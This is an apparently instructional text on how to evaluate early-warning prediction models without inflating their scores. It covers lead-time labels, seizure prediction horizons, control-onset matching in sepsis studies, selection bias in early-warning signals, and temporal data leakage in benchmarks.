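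An event near the start of a record can happen too early for any prediction to meet the required lead. Half of the sepsis patients in the Michigan study met the criteria within five hours of admission. With a required lead of six hours, none of them would have had a positive hour, because a useful warning would have had to come before they were admitted. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model still needs to know how many such cases there are, so the tester should report the number instead of leaving them out without saying so.

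### The seizure prediction horizon and the seizure occurrence period

*The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003) gives a version of the label rule for seizure prediction. The *seizure occurrence period* (SOP) is when the seizure is expected, and the *seizure prediction horizon* (SPH) is the minimum time between the alarm and the start of the SOP. A prediction is correct if the seizure occurs during the SOP and not during the SPH. The SPH is the required lead h, and the SOP is the warning window W.

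Winterhalder and colleagues derive the lengths of the seizure prediction horizon (SPH) and the seizure occurrence period (SOP) from the planned response. The SPH must be long enough for the response to happen, which may take only a few seconds for an implanted device but takes at least tens of seconds for a patient who has to get out of a swimming pool. The SOP has an upper limit because a patient warned of a seizure is anxious for the whole period, and a drug or electrical stimulation has to keep working until it ends.

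A long SOP also makes it easy to succeed by luck. If a device raises alarms at random, at a rate of F per hour, the chance that at least one falls in the right stretch before a given seizure is about

1 − e^(−F × SOP).

With one false alarm an hour and an SOP of 50 minutes, this comes to 57%. Alarms at regular intervals would catch 83%. Winterhalder and colleagues tested a real method, which compares current brain activity with a seizure-free reference period, on 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients with 88 seizures. With 0.15 false alarms allowed an hour, the share of seizures predicted rose faster than chance would produce as they lengthened the SOP to 36 minutes. After that it leveled off at about 50%, and the slight further rise was no greater than chance would produce.

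The SOP has no established correct length. *Addressing data limitations in seizure prediction through transfer learning* explains that there is no clear clinical definition of when the pre-seizure state begins or how long it lasts, so researchers often assign it a fixed length. *Preictal Period Optimization for Deep Learning-Based Epileptic Seizure Prediction* (2024) compares lengths of 60, 45, 30 and 15 minutes for each seizure. Lopes and colleagues use an SPH of 10 minutes and an SOP of 30, Wu and colleagues use 30 and 20, and the *Set Transformer* paper uses 3 and 30. A sensitivity (recall) of 90% would mean something different in each study.

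Some papers swap the names SPH and SOP, which can mislead readers. In the paper by Upadhyay and colleagues, the SPH runs from 35 to 5 minutes before the seizure and the SOP is the last five minutes. Under the original definitions, the same scheme has an SPH of 5 minutes and an SOP of 30. The larger problem is that the paper gives two rules for a successful prediction. One requires the alarm to come between 35 and 5 minutes before the seizure, and the other requires it to come *up to* 5 minutes before. The paper reports the same true positive rate, 99.18%, for both, so readers can't tell whether the patients had at least five minutes' notice or at most five.

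The review *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast* credits the two terms to Maiwald and colleagues, whose 2004 paper does define them, but the same research group had already published them in 2003. In *Seizure prediction*, Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2007) renamed the SPH the "intervention time", which is harder to misread.

Schelter and colleagues also show that merging the two periods into a single "prediction horizon" distorts the results. With an intervention time of four hours, an occurrence period of two hours and two false alarms a day, a patient spends four hours a day (17%) waiting for seizures that never come if the periods are kept separate, and twelve hours (50%) if they are merged. Merging also inflates the share of seizures predicted, because a seizure one hour after the alarm counts as predicted even though the treatment needs four hours.

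### Three labels that miss the required lead

A merged horizon can make a monitor look perfect even if it fires only at hours 98 and 99, too late to help the crew.

| How the tester scores the monitor | Positive hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm before the failure counts | – | 1 of 1 failures warned of, 100% |
| Label "fails within the next ten hours" | 90 to 99 | 2 of 10 hours flagged, 20% |
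| Required lead of six hours, W = 4 | 91 to 94 | 0 of 4 hours flagged, 0% |

*Wearable Epileptic Seizure Prediction System with Machine-Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Heart Rate* uses the most generous rule, counting a seizure as predicted if the alarm comes at any time from 15 minutes before it to the moment immediately before it. It calls these 15 minutes the prediction horizon, meaning the *longest* lead that counts, whereas Winterhalder and colleagues use the term for the shortest. Under this rule, one of the study's two measures of abnormal heart rhythm predicted 12 of 14 seizures, or 85.7%. This figure does not distinguish alarms that gave patients ten minutes to lie down from alarms that gave them ten seconds.

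Time stamps cause a smaller error that is harder to see. If the sensor software averages the pump's vibration over each hour and stamps the result with the hour at which averaging began, the value stamped 94 is not available until hour 95. A tester who goes by the stamp sees a warning at hour 94 with a lead of six hours, but the crew gets it at hour 95 with a lead of five, which is too late. The last of the four positive labels, at hours 91 to 94, therefore counts a late warning as correct. To avoid this, t should be the time at which the score comes out, after any averaging, smoothing and computing.

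Smoothing can shorten the lead considerably. Wu and colleagues raise an alarm only when the network classifies more than 70% of the samples in ten minutes of recording as pre-seizure. This prevents many false alarms, but it uses up part of the pre-seizure hour that the network has learned to recognize.

Forgetting to shift the label can make a model look perfect. Suppose the task is to predict the pump's vibration six hours ahead, neighboring hourly values have a correlation of 0.9, and each value depends on the past only through the one before it. The correlation between the vibration now and six hours later is then 0.9⁶, or 0.53, so repeating the present value gives a moderately good forecast. If the program doesn't shift the label column by six rows, the label is the present value, which is among the model's inputs, so the model can copy it and reach a correlation of 1. Shifting the column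 the wrong way is just as bad, because the label then comes from six hours earlier, which is also inside the 24-hour look-back window.

A milder form of this mistake is to use a label that covers a period starting right after the prediction. In *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, Gurjar and Camp (2026) try to forecast surges in alerts from a university's intrusion detection system, which monitors network traffic for attacks. They count alerts per minute and smooth the counts, so each minute's "intensity" is 30% of the new count plus 70% of the previous intensity. The label is 1 if the intensity reaches its 95th percentile at any time in the next 30 minutes, and the current intensity is one of the model's three inputs. The AUROC is above 0.99 for every class of alert.

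A lead of one minute is enough to satisfy this label, and the smoothing sometimes guarantees a positive label. If the intensity is now more than 1.43 times the threshold, 70% of it is still above the threshold, so the next minute will qualify even if no alert arrives. The label definition does not exclude minutes that are already in a surge, so some of the near-perfect score probably reflects surges already under way. Gurjar and Camp split the data chronologically and set the threshold on the training data alone, but neither precaution prevents this. They could measure the effect by removing minutes already in a surge, requiring a lead of, say, ten minutes, and comparing the model with a rule that predicts a surge whenever the intensity is already high.

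The tester can find all three mistakes by printing the labels from hour 85 to hour 105 for one known event, next to the time each score became available, and checking them by hand.

### Why training labels may use another horizon

The crew's needs determine the test label, but the training label only has to help the model learn, and the best label for training is not always the test label. Failures are scarce, and training on "the pump will fail within the next nine hours" gives nine positive hours per failure instead of four, including the late hours, when the signs are clearest. The model may learn only those late signs, but a test at a lead of six hours will reveal this as long as the test label is unchanged. For seizure prediction, Wu and colleagues label the whole hour before a seizure as positive in training, but count an alarm as correct only if it leaves 30 minutes before the seizure.

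Song, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Label Horizon Paradox*, studied the question systematically in forecasts of returns for stocks in the CSI 500, an index of medium-sized Chinese companies. They always tested on the same target, for example the return from today's market close to tomorrow's. For each of many minutes before the end of that period, they trained five copies of the same network on the return up to that minute. They measured performance as the correlation between forecast and actual returns on later, unseen data.

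| Test target | Best training horizon |
|---|---|
| Return from one close to the next | very early the next day, far shorter than the target |
| Return over the next 30 minutes | the full 30 minutes |
| Return over the next 90 minutes | somewhere in between |

Their explanation is that a longer horizon adds both signal and noise to the label. The market takes time to absorb information, so the return over a few minutes may contain only part of what the inputs could predict. But prices also drift at random, and that drift keeps building up. In their linear model, the squared correlation with the test target is proportional to

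α² / (α² + K(δ + δ₀)),

where δ is the training horizon, α the share of the signal that prices have absorbed by then, K a constant that reflects how much noise gets into the trained model, and δ₀ a fixed offset. Overnight news is in the price soon after the market opens, so α stays near 1 while the noise term grows. If that term grows from 1 to 3 over the day, the expression falls from 1/2 to 1/4. This is why the best label for next-day returns is an early one. Over 30 minutes the market is still absorbing the news, so α is rising fast enough to outweigh the noise.

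Song and colleagues then built a method that chooses the horizon during training. For next-day returns, it beat training on the exact target with all ten kinds of network and on all three Chinese indices they tried. With one standard network on the CSI 500, the correlation rose from 0.085 to 0.103. For the 30-minute target, where the exact label was already best, it only matched ordinary training.

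Stock returns are far noisier than most pump readings, and they are continuous quantities, not events. The specific numbers may therefore carry over less well than the general finding that the best training horizon can be shorter than the target or equal to it, and that nobody knows which in advance. A tester can tune the training horizon like any other setting, provided the tuning uses separate validation data labeled with the real required lead. Choosing the horizon that does best on the test data will make the final score too high.

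### Performance against lead

Plotting the score against the required lead reveals many of these mistakes. The tester recomputes the labels and the score at each lead, from one step to well past the lead that the response needs. W and the set of events should stay the same at every lead. Otherwise, events near the start of a record drop out as the lead grows, and the curve reflects both the longer lead and the change in events.

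The curve should normally fall, because there are fewer signs of an event the further off it is. When Song and colleagues left out a warm-up stage that averages over all horizons, their method put most of its weight on the earliest horizons, whose labels correlate most strongly with the inputs. The correct curve is easy to calculate for the vibration example, where the model repeats the present value.

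| Lead | Correlation, labels shifted correctly | Correlation, labels never shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 6 hours | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 24 hours | 0.08 | 1.00 |

A curve that stays flat or rises is a reason for distrust, but it isn't proof of an error, because some of the causes may change slowly, as with the risk of a return to drinking. To tell slow causes from a fault, the tester can train a second model on slow facts alone, such as the pump's age and type. If the second model does as well as the full model at every lead, the full model is mostly identifying which pumps fail and gives little information about when. The tester can also compare a pump's scores at hours 91 to 94 with its scores a week earlier. A model that gives real warnings should score the later hours higher.

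Sepsis can develop within hours, so a model that predicts it equally well two days ahead may be picking out frail patients, or hospital stays that differ in some other way, without detecting early signs of infection. *A scoping review of machine learning for sepsis prediction* describes models with similar results at 12, 24 and 48 hours before sepsis and treats their consistency as clinically significant. It also praises a model for its higher scores with a 12-hour window. These may be good models, but similar results across lead times are a reason to examine how the studies chose their labels and comparison cases.

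The seizure results of Wu and colleagues show why the plot should extend beyond the training horizon. The training label began 60 minutes before each seizure and an alarm needs ten minutes of recording, so the system could give at most about 50 minutes' warning. Its first alarm came 48 minutes before the seizure on average, which is close to that limit. It would be odd if every patient's brain changed exactly an hour before a seizure, so either the change starts earlier or the network is responding to some other difference between the pieces of recording. Running the monitor on the period from three hours to one hour before each seizure, which Wu and colleagues left unlabelled, would help to show which.

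A tester who plots results over many leads can also pick a flattering one. Schelter and colleagues tried 72 combinations of intervention time and occurrence period on long recordings from four patients, with intervention times from two minutes to about four hours. They tested whether each combination beat a random predictor at the 5% significance level, so about 5% should have passed by luck. Against a lenient random predictor, 35% to 46% passed. Against a stricter one, which accounts for picking the best of 15 pairs of electrode signals, the shares for the four patients were 13%, 6%, 7% and 4%, so for three of them the method did about as well as luck. The best combination also varied widely between patients. Reporting only each patient's best lead would have given four impressive results, so the tester has to fix the required lead before drawing the plot.

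## Choosing comparison moments in records where nothing happened

A healthy pump has no failure to count the required six hours back from. Suppose its record runs from hour 1 to hour 400, when the crew stops it for planned service. To compare it with the pump that failed at hour 100, the tester must either give it a stand-in failure time, called a *control onset*, or use its whole record.

| Control onset for the healthy pump | Hours compared | Question the test answers |
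|---|---|---|
| End of the record, hour 400 | 394 | Does the model separate a pump about to fail from a pump about to be serviced? |
| Random hour, say 250 | 244 | Does it separate a pump about to fail from a healthy pump at an arbitrary time? |
| Same running time as the failure, hour 100 | 94 | Does it separate two pumps that have run equally long? |
| Same fraction of the record (halfway, if the failed pump's record runs to hour 200), hour 200 | 194 | Does it separate two pumps equally far through their records? |
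| None | 24 to 391 | At any hour, does a higher score mean that a failure is more likely in the warning window? |

The last row starts at hour 24 because the model uses 24 hours of data, and stops at hour 391 because the warning window for any later hour would run past the end of the record.

Researchers often don't report how they chose comparison moments. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, reviewed 22 studies of intensive care patients, and 16 gave no details of how they chose these moments, called control onsets. Of the other six, four used a random time, one used the same number of hours since admission, and one used the same fraction of the stay. The reviewers suspect that studies that ignore the question tend to compare septic patients with patients who are about to go home, as in the first row of the table.

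### Quiet endings and other giveaways

Operators take the load off a pump before a planned stop, so a model can easily tell its last hours from those of a failing pump just by recognizing that it is idling. Similarly, hospital patients go home when they are well. In *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) stopped using the hours before discharge because those hours made the task "too easy". According to the 2021 review, their results dropped drastically compared with their earlier work, although the new model did better than the old one when they tested both in the same way.

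In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) measured how much such a choice can affect results, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. When they predicted deaths from data 24 hours before each patient died or went home, AUROC was 0.963. Their second task, predicting low potassium in the blood, gives a cleaner comparison. A model trained and tested 12 hours before each potassium test scored 0.897. When they ran the same model every 12 hours from admission, as a hospital would, it scored 0.740. A model trained at those regular times scored 0.829 when evaluated the same way, so counting back from the potassium test had produced a worse model as well as an inflated score.

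Choosing a random hour as the onset time for patients without sepsis avoids most of the quiet hours but can introduce a difference in timing. Sepsis tends to begin early in a stay, while a random hour can fall anywhere in it, so a model can do well by telling early hours from late ones.

Futoma and colleagues matched each septic patient with four controls and placed each control's onset at the same fraction of the stay. Moor, Horn and colleagues (2019), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks*, object that septic patients and controls may stay for different lengths of time. If sepsis begins at hour 50 of a 200-hour stay, the matching point in a 40-hour stay is hour 10. The model then gets 50 hours of data for one patient and 10 for the other, and a neural network could use that difference to tell them apart. Futoma and colleagues reduced this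 problem by choosing controls with similar lengths of stay. The 2019 study avoided it by giving each septic patient ten controls and placing the controls' onsets at the same number of hours after admission as the patient's.

To check the matching, the tester can train a second model on only the running time at the moment of prediction. This model should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on a well-matched test. A higher score is acceptable on a test that uses every hour, because the crew also knows how long the pump has run, but the early-warning model has to beat that score.

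### One model, two hospital datasets, three strategies

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested one model in several ways to find out how much these choices matter. The model was a neural network trained on US intensive care records (67,056 stays, 5.6% with sepsis) to estimate, every hour, the risk that sepsis would begin within six hours. They tested it on US patients held back from training and, without retraining, on patients at the Charité, the university hospital in Berlin (40,132 stays, 10.3% with sepsis).

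The study used three evaluation strategies. *Fixed-horizon* evaluation takes one score per patient, from six hours before the onset or control onset. *Peak-score* evaluation takes the patient's highest score before that onset, since an alarm goes off once any score crosses the threshold. *Continuous* evaluation takes every hourly score before the onset, counting the last six hours before sepsis as positive and all other hours as negative. For this strategy, the study gave less weight to each hour of a long stay so that long stays would not dominate.

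Do and colleagues ran each strategy twice. In the unmatched version, the onset for each control (a patient without sepsis) was the end of the record, either discharge or the seventh day, whichever came first. In the matched version, they paired each control with a random septic patient whose onset came no later than the end of the control's record, and assigned the control that patient's onset hour.

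| Strategy | AUROC in Berlin, unmatched | Change with matching, US | Change with matching, Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, 6 hours | 0.61 | −0.14 | almost none |
| Continuous, 6 hours | 0.67 | −0.06 | almost none |
| Peak score | about the same as continuous | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The calm hours before discharge explain the two falls in the US data. In the unmatched fixed-horizon test, every comparison hour for a discharged patient comes six hours before the patient leaves, so matching removes a large advantage. In the continuous test, only some of the comparison hours fall in this calm period, so matching removes less. The model's average risk score for unmatched controls fell markedly as discharge approached, while the score for matched controls stayed closer to that of the septic patients, which supports this explanation.

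In Berlin too, the fixed-horizon figure was higher without matching at most horizons. Matching made little difference at six hours, but that was an exception and doesn't mean that discharge is unimportant there.

Matching also changes how well the model seems to transfer to new data. Without matching, its continuous AUROC fell from 0.84 in the US to 0.67 in Berlin, a loss of 0.17. With matching, the loss was 0.11, so about a third of the apparent drop came from easy comparison hours in the US data. Differences in the labels may explain some of the rest. The Berlin records had no microbiology results, so Do and colleagues inferred a suspected infection from three days of antibiotics.

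### Why long records have high peaks

Peak scores moved the other way because a longer record has more chances to produce a high score. Suppose that the scores are pure noise, with every hourly score drawn independently from the same distribution. A septic patient has m hours before onset and a control patient has n. The highest of the m + n scores is equally likely to fall in any of those hours, so the chance that it belongs to the septic patient, which is the AUROC, is

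m / (m + n).

If each patient is represented by their highest hourly score, a model with no skill has an AUROC of 0.33 when the septic patient's record covers 24 hours and the control's covers 48. If the lengths are swapped, its AUROC is 0.67. It gets 0.5 only when the records are equally long. Real scores are similar from one hour to the next, so the effect is weaker in practice, but it is probably part of the reason the Epic Sepsis Model fell below 0.5 at Michigan. At the opposite extreme, a rule that reacts only to the length of a language model's response can reach an AUROC near 1.

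Do and colleagues attribute the gains from matching to the controls' longer records. In Berlin, though, the median stay was 1.0 day for patients without sepsis and 2.0 days for those with it. Their explanation can still hold, because the test excludes everything after onset, but only if sepsis began fairly early in most of the stays where it occurred.

Peak scores can also be limited to a fixed period, such as the six hours before onset. On the US data, matching then *lowered* the AUROC. Do and colleagues attribute this reversal to having to exclude patients whose stays were shorter than the period. Another likely reason is that every patient now contributes the same number of hours, so length of stay no longer matters and the only remaining effect is that patients are stable before discharge.

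Some bias remains after matching. A control who stayed for ten hours can be paired only with a patient whose sepsis began within ten hours, while a control who stayed for a week can be paired with almost any patient with sepsis. Control onsets therefore tend to come somewhat earlier than real ones. A tester can measure this bias by replacing the model's scores with random numbers and repeating the peak-score test. Any clear departure from 0.5 comes from record length.

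Length of stay also matters when the tester uses every hour, because a patient who stays 30 days contributes 30 times as many hours as one who stays a day. When Sherman and colleagues trained a model to predict death each day, drawing six random days from every patient instead of using all days raised AUROC from 0.882 to 0.900. For testing, equal weight per patient is right for measuring how well the model works for a typical patient, while equal weight per hour is right for measuring the workload of the staff who answer the alarms.

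### Four ways of asking about sepsis

Lauritsen and colleagues tested two more framings besides the exact-12-hour and six-hourly ones described earlier, using 19,976 Danish hospital admissions and five algorithms per framing. In both, the models predicted whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours. In one, they made a prediction every six hours, but only once an organ-failure score had risen above zero. In the other, they made a prediction whenever staff assessed the patient's vital signs.

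| When the model makes a prediction | Negatives per positive | Best AUROC | Best AUPRC | Best AUPRC divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 hours before onset | 15 | 0.906 | 0.466 | 7 |
| Every 6 hours | 750 | 0.756 | 0.007 | 5 |
| Every 6 hours, after first sign of organ failure | 483 | 0.747 | 0.011 | 5 |
| At each staff assessment | 244 | 0.779 | 0.192 | 47 |

All five algorithms had a higher AUROC in the first framing than in the second, by 0.02 to 0.34. The AUPRC was more than sixty times as high, but most of that difference arises because picking one moment from each admission raises the base rate of a rare event to 6%. Relative to the base rate, the AUPRC was only slightly higher in the first framing than in the second, and it was far higher in the fourth than in either.

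The fourth framing has advantages that may not carry over to a model that runs around the clock. Heart rate was missing from 37% of the samples in the first two framings and from none in the fourth. Staff also decide how often to assess each patient, so the timing of an assessment may reflect how worried they are. The fourth framing is acceptable if the hospital plans to run the model only at those assessments.

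The model trained with the first framing also wrongly associated *high* blood oxygen with a greater risk of sepsis, while the models from the other three framings did not. Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the first framing introduced a bias. Checking whether a model's main associations make medical sense is therefore another way to notice badly chosen comparison moments.

### Childbirth and heart attacks

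The problem is older than machine learning. Medical researchers often use case-control studies, which compare people who had an event (cases) with people who did not (controls). Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, argue that many such studies can't support predictions because they observe cases only at a fixed time before the event. Doctors, however, see people at every stage of the gradual move from health to disease. The paper calls the resulting error *temporal bias*.

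Yuan and colleagues' clearest example is childbirth. Using US insurance claims from 2015, they matched 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December with 30,000 who did not, by age and ZIP code. They trained models on one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. The models did very well when tested on the same kind of month, because a woman's medical records already show her pregnancy three months before she gives birth.

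They then gave the same models everyone's claims from January and asked them to predict who would give birth that year, and performance collapsed. Many women who gave birth in the last three months of the year were not yet pregnant in January, and the models confidently predicted that they would not give birth. Models trained on January claims did better on this test, but not as well as the first models had on the original test, and their scores for these women were suitably uncertain.

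The two tests also differ in lead time. One has a fixed lead of three months, while a January prediction about a December birth is made eleven months ahead, so some of the collapse would have happened in any fair test at the longer lead. But the flawed test also ranked the wrong model first. A neural network beat a simple logistic regression when both predicted from three months before the birth, but did worse when both used the January claims.

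The heart attack example concerns lipoprotein(a), a protein in the blood. A large international study found higher levels in patients at the time of a heart attack than in healthy controls. If the level rises only shortly before an attack, a doctor who measures it years earlier will learn much less than the study suggests. Yuan and colleagues had no earlier measurements, so they simulated them. For each patient, they assumed a lower starting level, drew a path from there to the level at the attack, and took the level at a random point on the path. With smoothly rising paths, the association between the protein and heart attacks was only 17% to 64% as strong as the published one. It kept nearly all its strength only if the level jumped at the start of the path and then stayed high.

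This simulation assumes that lipoprotein(a) levels rise before a heart attack, so it can't show that the published association is too strong. If levels are largely inherited and stable, there is little bias. Yuan and colleagues reply that they vary within individuals. In 7,128 patients with repeated tests, the typical variation was 12 mg/dl around an average of 49. But this doesn't show that levels rise before a heart attack, which only repeated measurements before the attack could establish.

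One suggested remedy is to observe each case at a random distance from the event, with distances long enough to cover the whole path from health to disease. Another is to take many observations from each case and weight them by how common they are in practice. The simplest is to choose a date that does not depend on the outcome, such as the first of January or a birthday, and make a prediction for everyone on that date. For pumps, this could mean scoring each one at 06:00 every Monday.

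### Studying only the records that ended badly

Some testers avoid having to choose control onsets by using only records of past disasters. They look at the data before each disaster and report how often a warning sign appeared.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pumps fail and 18 of those rattled beforehand. A study of only the failures would find that 90% rattled. But if 98 of the 980 healthy pumps also rattled at some point, only 18 of the 116 rattling pumps failed, or 16%. Lawyers call confusing these two percentages the prosecutor's fallacy. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, take the name from a California criminal case in which an expert witness testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968 because several innocent people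 may match in a city of millions.

Boettiger and Hastings show that studying only disasters can create warning signs where there is no underlying cause, which is worse than hiding false alarms. Ecologists look for tipping points, at which a slow change, such as overfishing, makes a population collapse suddenly. In theory, the population fluctuates more before a tipping point (rising variance), and each value resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation).

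Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under conditions that never changed, so no tipping point was approaching. Chance fluctuations occasionally pushed the population too low to recover. They selected 266 simulations that had collapsed, cut each record off just before the collapse, and checked whether variance and autocorrelation had been rising. Both rose more often than in simulations of the same population that were not selected for collapse.

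This happens because a stable population tends to return to its normal size more strongly the further it strays, so it can cross the threshold only through a quick series of losses. Such a series looks like rising variance and autocorrelation. Populations that strayed almost as far and recovered would have shown much the same pattern, but the selection left them out.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that a collapse was still unlikely when the forecast was made, because the population was being pulled back towards its normal size, so the fact that these populations did collapse doesn't show that the signs were right. In a practical test, whether the signs were right depends on how many similar episodes ended in recovery, and counting those requires a sample that includes the recoveries.

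Requiring a minimum lead helps somewhat, because the tester ignores alarms that come too late for a response. If the final series of losses lasts 20 steps and the response takes 50, the tester counts only alarms from before the losses began, when the record looked normal. This helps only when the required lead is longer than the final series of losses, and it doesn't address signs that are common in healthy records.

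Real markets show the same gap between the two percentages. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability rose before every known financial crash, a recall of 100%, but also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show such signs even though they have no tipping point.

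### One chosen hour or every hour

With a fixed horizon, each patient contributes one score at each lead, so the proportion of positive cases stays the same if the tester keeps the same patients throughout. A fall in AUROC or AUPRC as the lead grows from two hours to six then reflects the longer lead. In continuous evaluation as Do and colleagues define it, a longer horizon turns more hours into positives, which raises the base rate and makes AUPRC and precision hard to compare across horizons. Do and colleagues had to divide both measures by the base rate at each horizon.

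The main objection, as with the exact-12-hour framing, is that users don't know when to look. Lauritsen and colleagues add that the recall and false-alarm rate from such a test have no direct clinical meaning. If a model flags 5% of healthy pumps at one chosen hour, the crew still doesn't know how many alarms to expect from a pump scored 24 times a day.

Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation without matching, because hospitals monitor patients from admission to discharge and the model will score the calm hours too. This is right for estimating how a model will perform on the ward. But a model can get a good AUROC from those hours by recognizing patients who are obviously getting better, which doesn't require a warning system. In the US data, matching lowered the continuous AUROC from 0.84 to 0.78. Reporting both figures would show how much of the performance depends on easy hours.

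Continuous evaluation, as Do and colleagues define it, also sets no minimum lead time, because the only question is whether sepsis will begin within six hours. According to the 2021 review, any such test requires deciding how early or late an alarm may come and still count.

The tester can already make that decision by applying the pump label rule to every hour of every record. This keeps the six-hour requirement, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance when the failure will come. A fixed-horizon test with matched onsets is still useful alongside this rule for plotting performance against lead time and comparing models.

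Futoma and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2017. They used matched onsets to compare their models from zero to 12 hours before sepsis, then ran the best one hour by hour through whole stays, as it would run on the ward. They counted any alarm for a patient who never developed sepsis as false. For patients who did, an alarm counted as correct only if it came within the 48 hours before onset. They set no minimum lead, so an alarm at the hour of onset also counted.

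## Restricting inputs to what was known at prediction time

A test can have the right onsets, labels and comparison hours and still give the model information from the future. To rule this out, the tester needs two times for every input. The *event time* is when the thing happened, such as when a sensor took a reading. The *availability time* is when the record reached the system that computes the score. A reading taken at hour 93 that arrives at hour 96 has an event time of 93 and an availability time of 96. An input may affect the score at time t only if its availability time is t or earlier, regardless of its event time.

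Historical files often hold only event times, so cutting the file at hour 94 keeps the late reading. If nobody recorded the arrival times, the tester can log the live feed for a few weeks, measure the delays, and apply a cautious delay to the old data. Bitemporal databases store both event and arrival times, so a query called an as-of join can match each prediction with the newest record that had arrived when the prediction was made.

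### Past labels as inputs

Past labels can be useful inputs because a pump that failed recently may fail again, but they can be used only once they are complete. The label for hour 94 records whether a failure begins in hours 100 to 103, so it is not complete until hour 103. In general, the label for time t is complete at t + h + W − 1, which is nine hours after t for the pump. At hour 94, the newest complete label is for hour 85.

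Many test programs go through the record in order, score each prediction, and then give the model the true label before it makes the next one. For the pump that fails at hour 100, the labels at hours 91 to 94 are 1. A rule that repeats the previous label would miss hour 91 but get hours 92, 93 and 94 right, so its recall would be 75% even though it uses no other information about the pump.

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, found this mistake in the Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB), a widely used public collection of datasets for testing models of networks that change over time. One of its tasks is to forecast how someone's activity will divide among several options, such as a listener's time among music genres. The other datasets for this task cover Reddit posts, crypto token trades, and yearly farm trade between countries.

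Wang and colleagues give every label a *query time*, when the model must predict it, and an *availability time*, when the last interaction the label summarizes has happened. A test is sound if, at each query time, the model has received only interactions from before that time and labels whose availability time has come. Interactions stamped with exactly the query time are excluded because they may be part of the answer. None of the four datasets met this standard.

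According to the documentation, each label in the three daily datasets covers the week after its date. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing the labels with the interactions recorded on each day from eight days before that date to eight days after it. The match spiked about five days after the date because each label covered a single day. A label for a whole week should have matched all seven days about equally well. The labels were not complete until six or seven days after their date, but the test program gave each one to the model before the next day's prediction. The model therefore always had the person's activity for the days just before the target day, which turned a forecast about five days ahead into a forecast one day ahead.

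In the trade dataset, the input records leaked the labels. Each label is the distribution of one country's trade among its partners in a year, and all trade records for that year carry the same time stamp. The program passed those records to the model before the model made its prediction. A rule that added them up scored a perfect 1.000 on NDCG@10, which measures how well a model ranks the top ten options. The same rule scored 0.855 when given only earlier years' records.

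Wang and colleagues then reran the methods, withholding each interaction and label until it was available. They did this in training and validation as well as in the test, because a model trained on labels it received too early learns to rely on information it won't have in the corrected test.

| Method | Music genres | Reddit | Crypto tokens | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 0.357 → 0.311 | 0.369 → 0.308 | 0.430 → 0.362 | 0.855 → 0.855 |
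| NAVIS, reading past labels | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.513 → 0.439 | 0.863 → 0.863 |
| NAVIS, reading past interactions | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.444 → 0.444 | 0.998 → 0.863 |
| Weighted mix of simple averages | 0.542 → 0.530 | 0.580 → 0.561 | 0.513 → 0.454 | 1.000 → 0.863 |

NAVIS, the leading learned method, has two versions, and its developers had reported that the one using past labels as input was better on all three daily datasets. After the correction, that version was worse on all three, and on the crypto data it fell from a tie for first place to seventh of eight. The mix of simple averages, which has no trained parameters apart from its weights, came first on every daily dataset. A researcher who followed the old leaderboard would have chosen the wrong kind of input and expected too high a score.

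In the daily datasets, the model also received about 100 interactions from after each query time, some from as much as 2.3 hours later. Removing them changed the scores of two simple counting rules by at most 0.0002, presumably because a few hours of activity add little information about a day five days later.

In their audit, Wang and colleagues reran only one learned model, NAVIS, and kept the settings its developers had chosen under the old test. They refitted the simple mixes, which may favor the mixes. The corrected test still releases each past label as soon as its day ends, although a real system would receive it later. An ordinary as-of join would not have caught the error in the old test, because it would have used the date on the label.

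### Common leaks in a pump's record

Most leaks of future information come from routine data preparation. Suppose the pump vibrates at a steady 2 mm/s until hour 95 and at 7 mm/s from hour 96 until it fails at hour 100, when its record ends. Nothing is wrong yet at hour 94, but any of the following steps can let information from later hours affect that hour's score.

| Preparation step | What enters the score at hour 94 | Remedy |
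|---|---|---|
| Five-hour average centered on t | 3.0 mm/s, because it includes hour 96 | Average only the latest five hours |
| Filling a gap at hours 94 and 95 on a straight line between its neighbors | 3.7 mm/s, on the way up to hour 96 | Carry the last reading forward and note its age |
| Subtracting the mean of the whole record | −0.25, because the mean is 2.25 | Use the mean up to t, or a mean from the training data |
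| Correcting old readings after a sensor check at hour 98 | A value nobody had at hour 94 | Keep every version with its arrival time |
| Joining the sensor table to the repair table, then cutting at t | "One repair", for the failure at hour 100 | Cut every table at t, then join |

Scaling by the whole record's mean causes a data leak that is easy to overlook because it affects every hour of the record. A healthy pump running steadily at 2 mm/s gets a scaled reading of 0 at every hour. The failing pump gets −0.25 from its first hour, so a model can identify it days before anything has gone wrong. A plot of the model's score against lead will then barely fall as the lead grows, which is one sign of a data leak.

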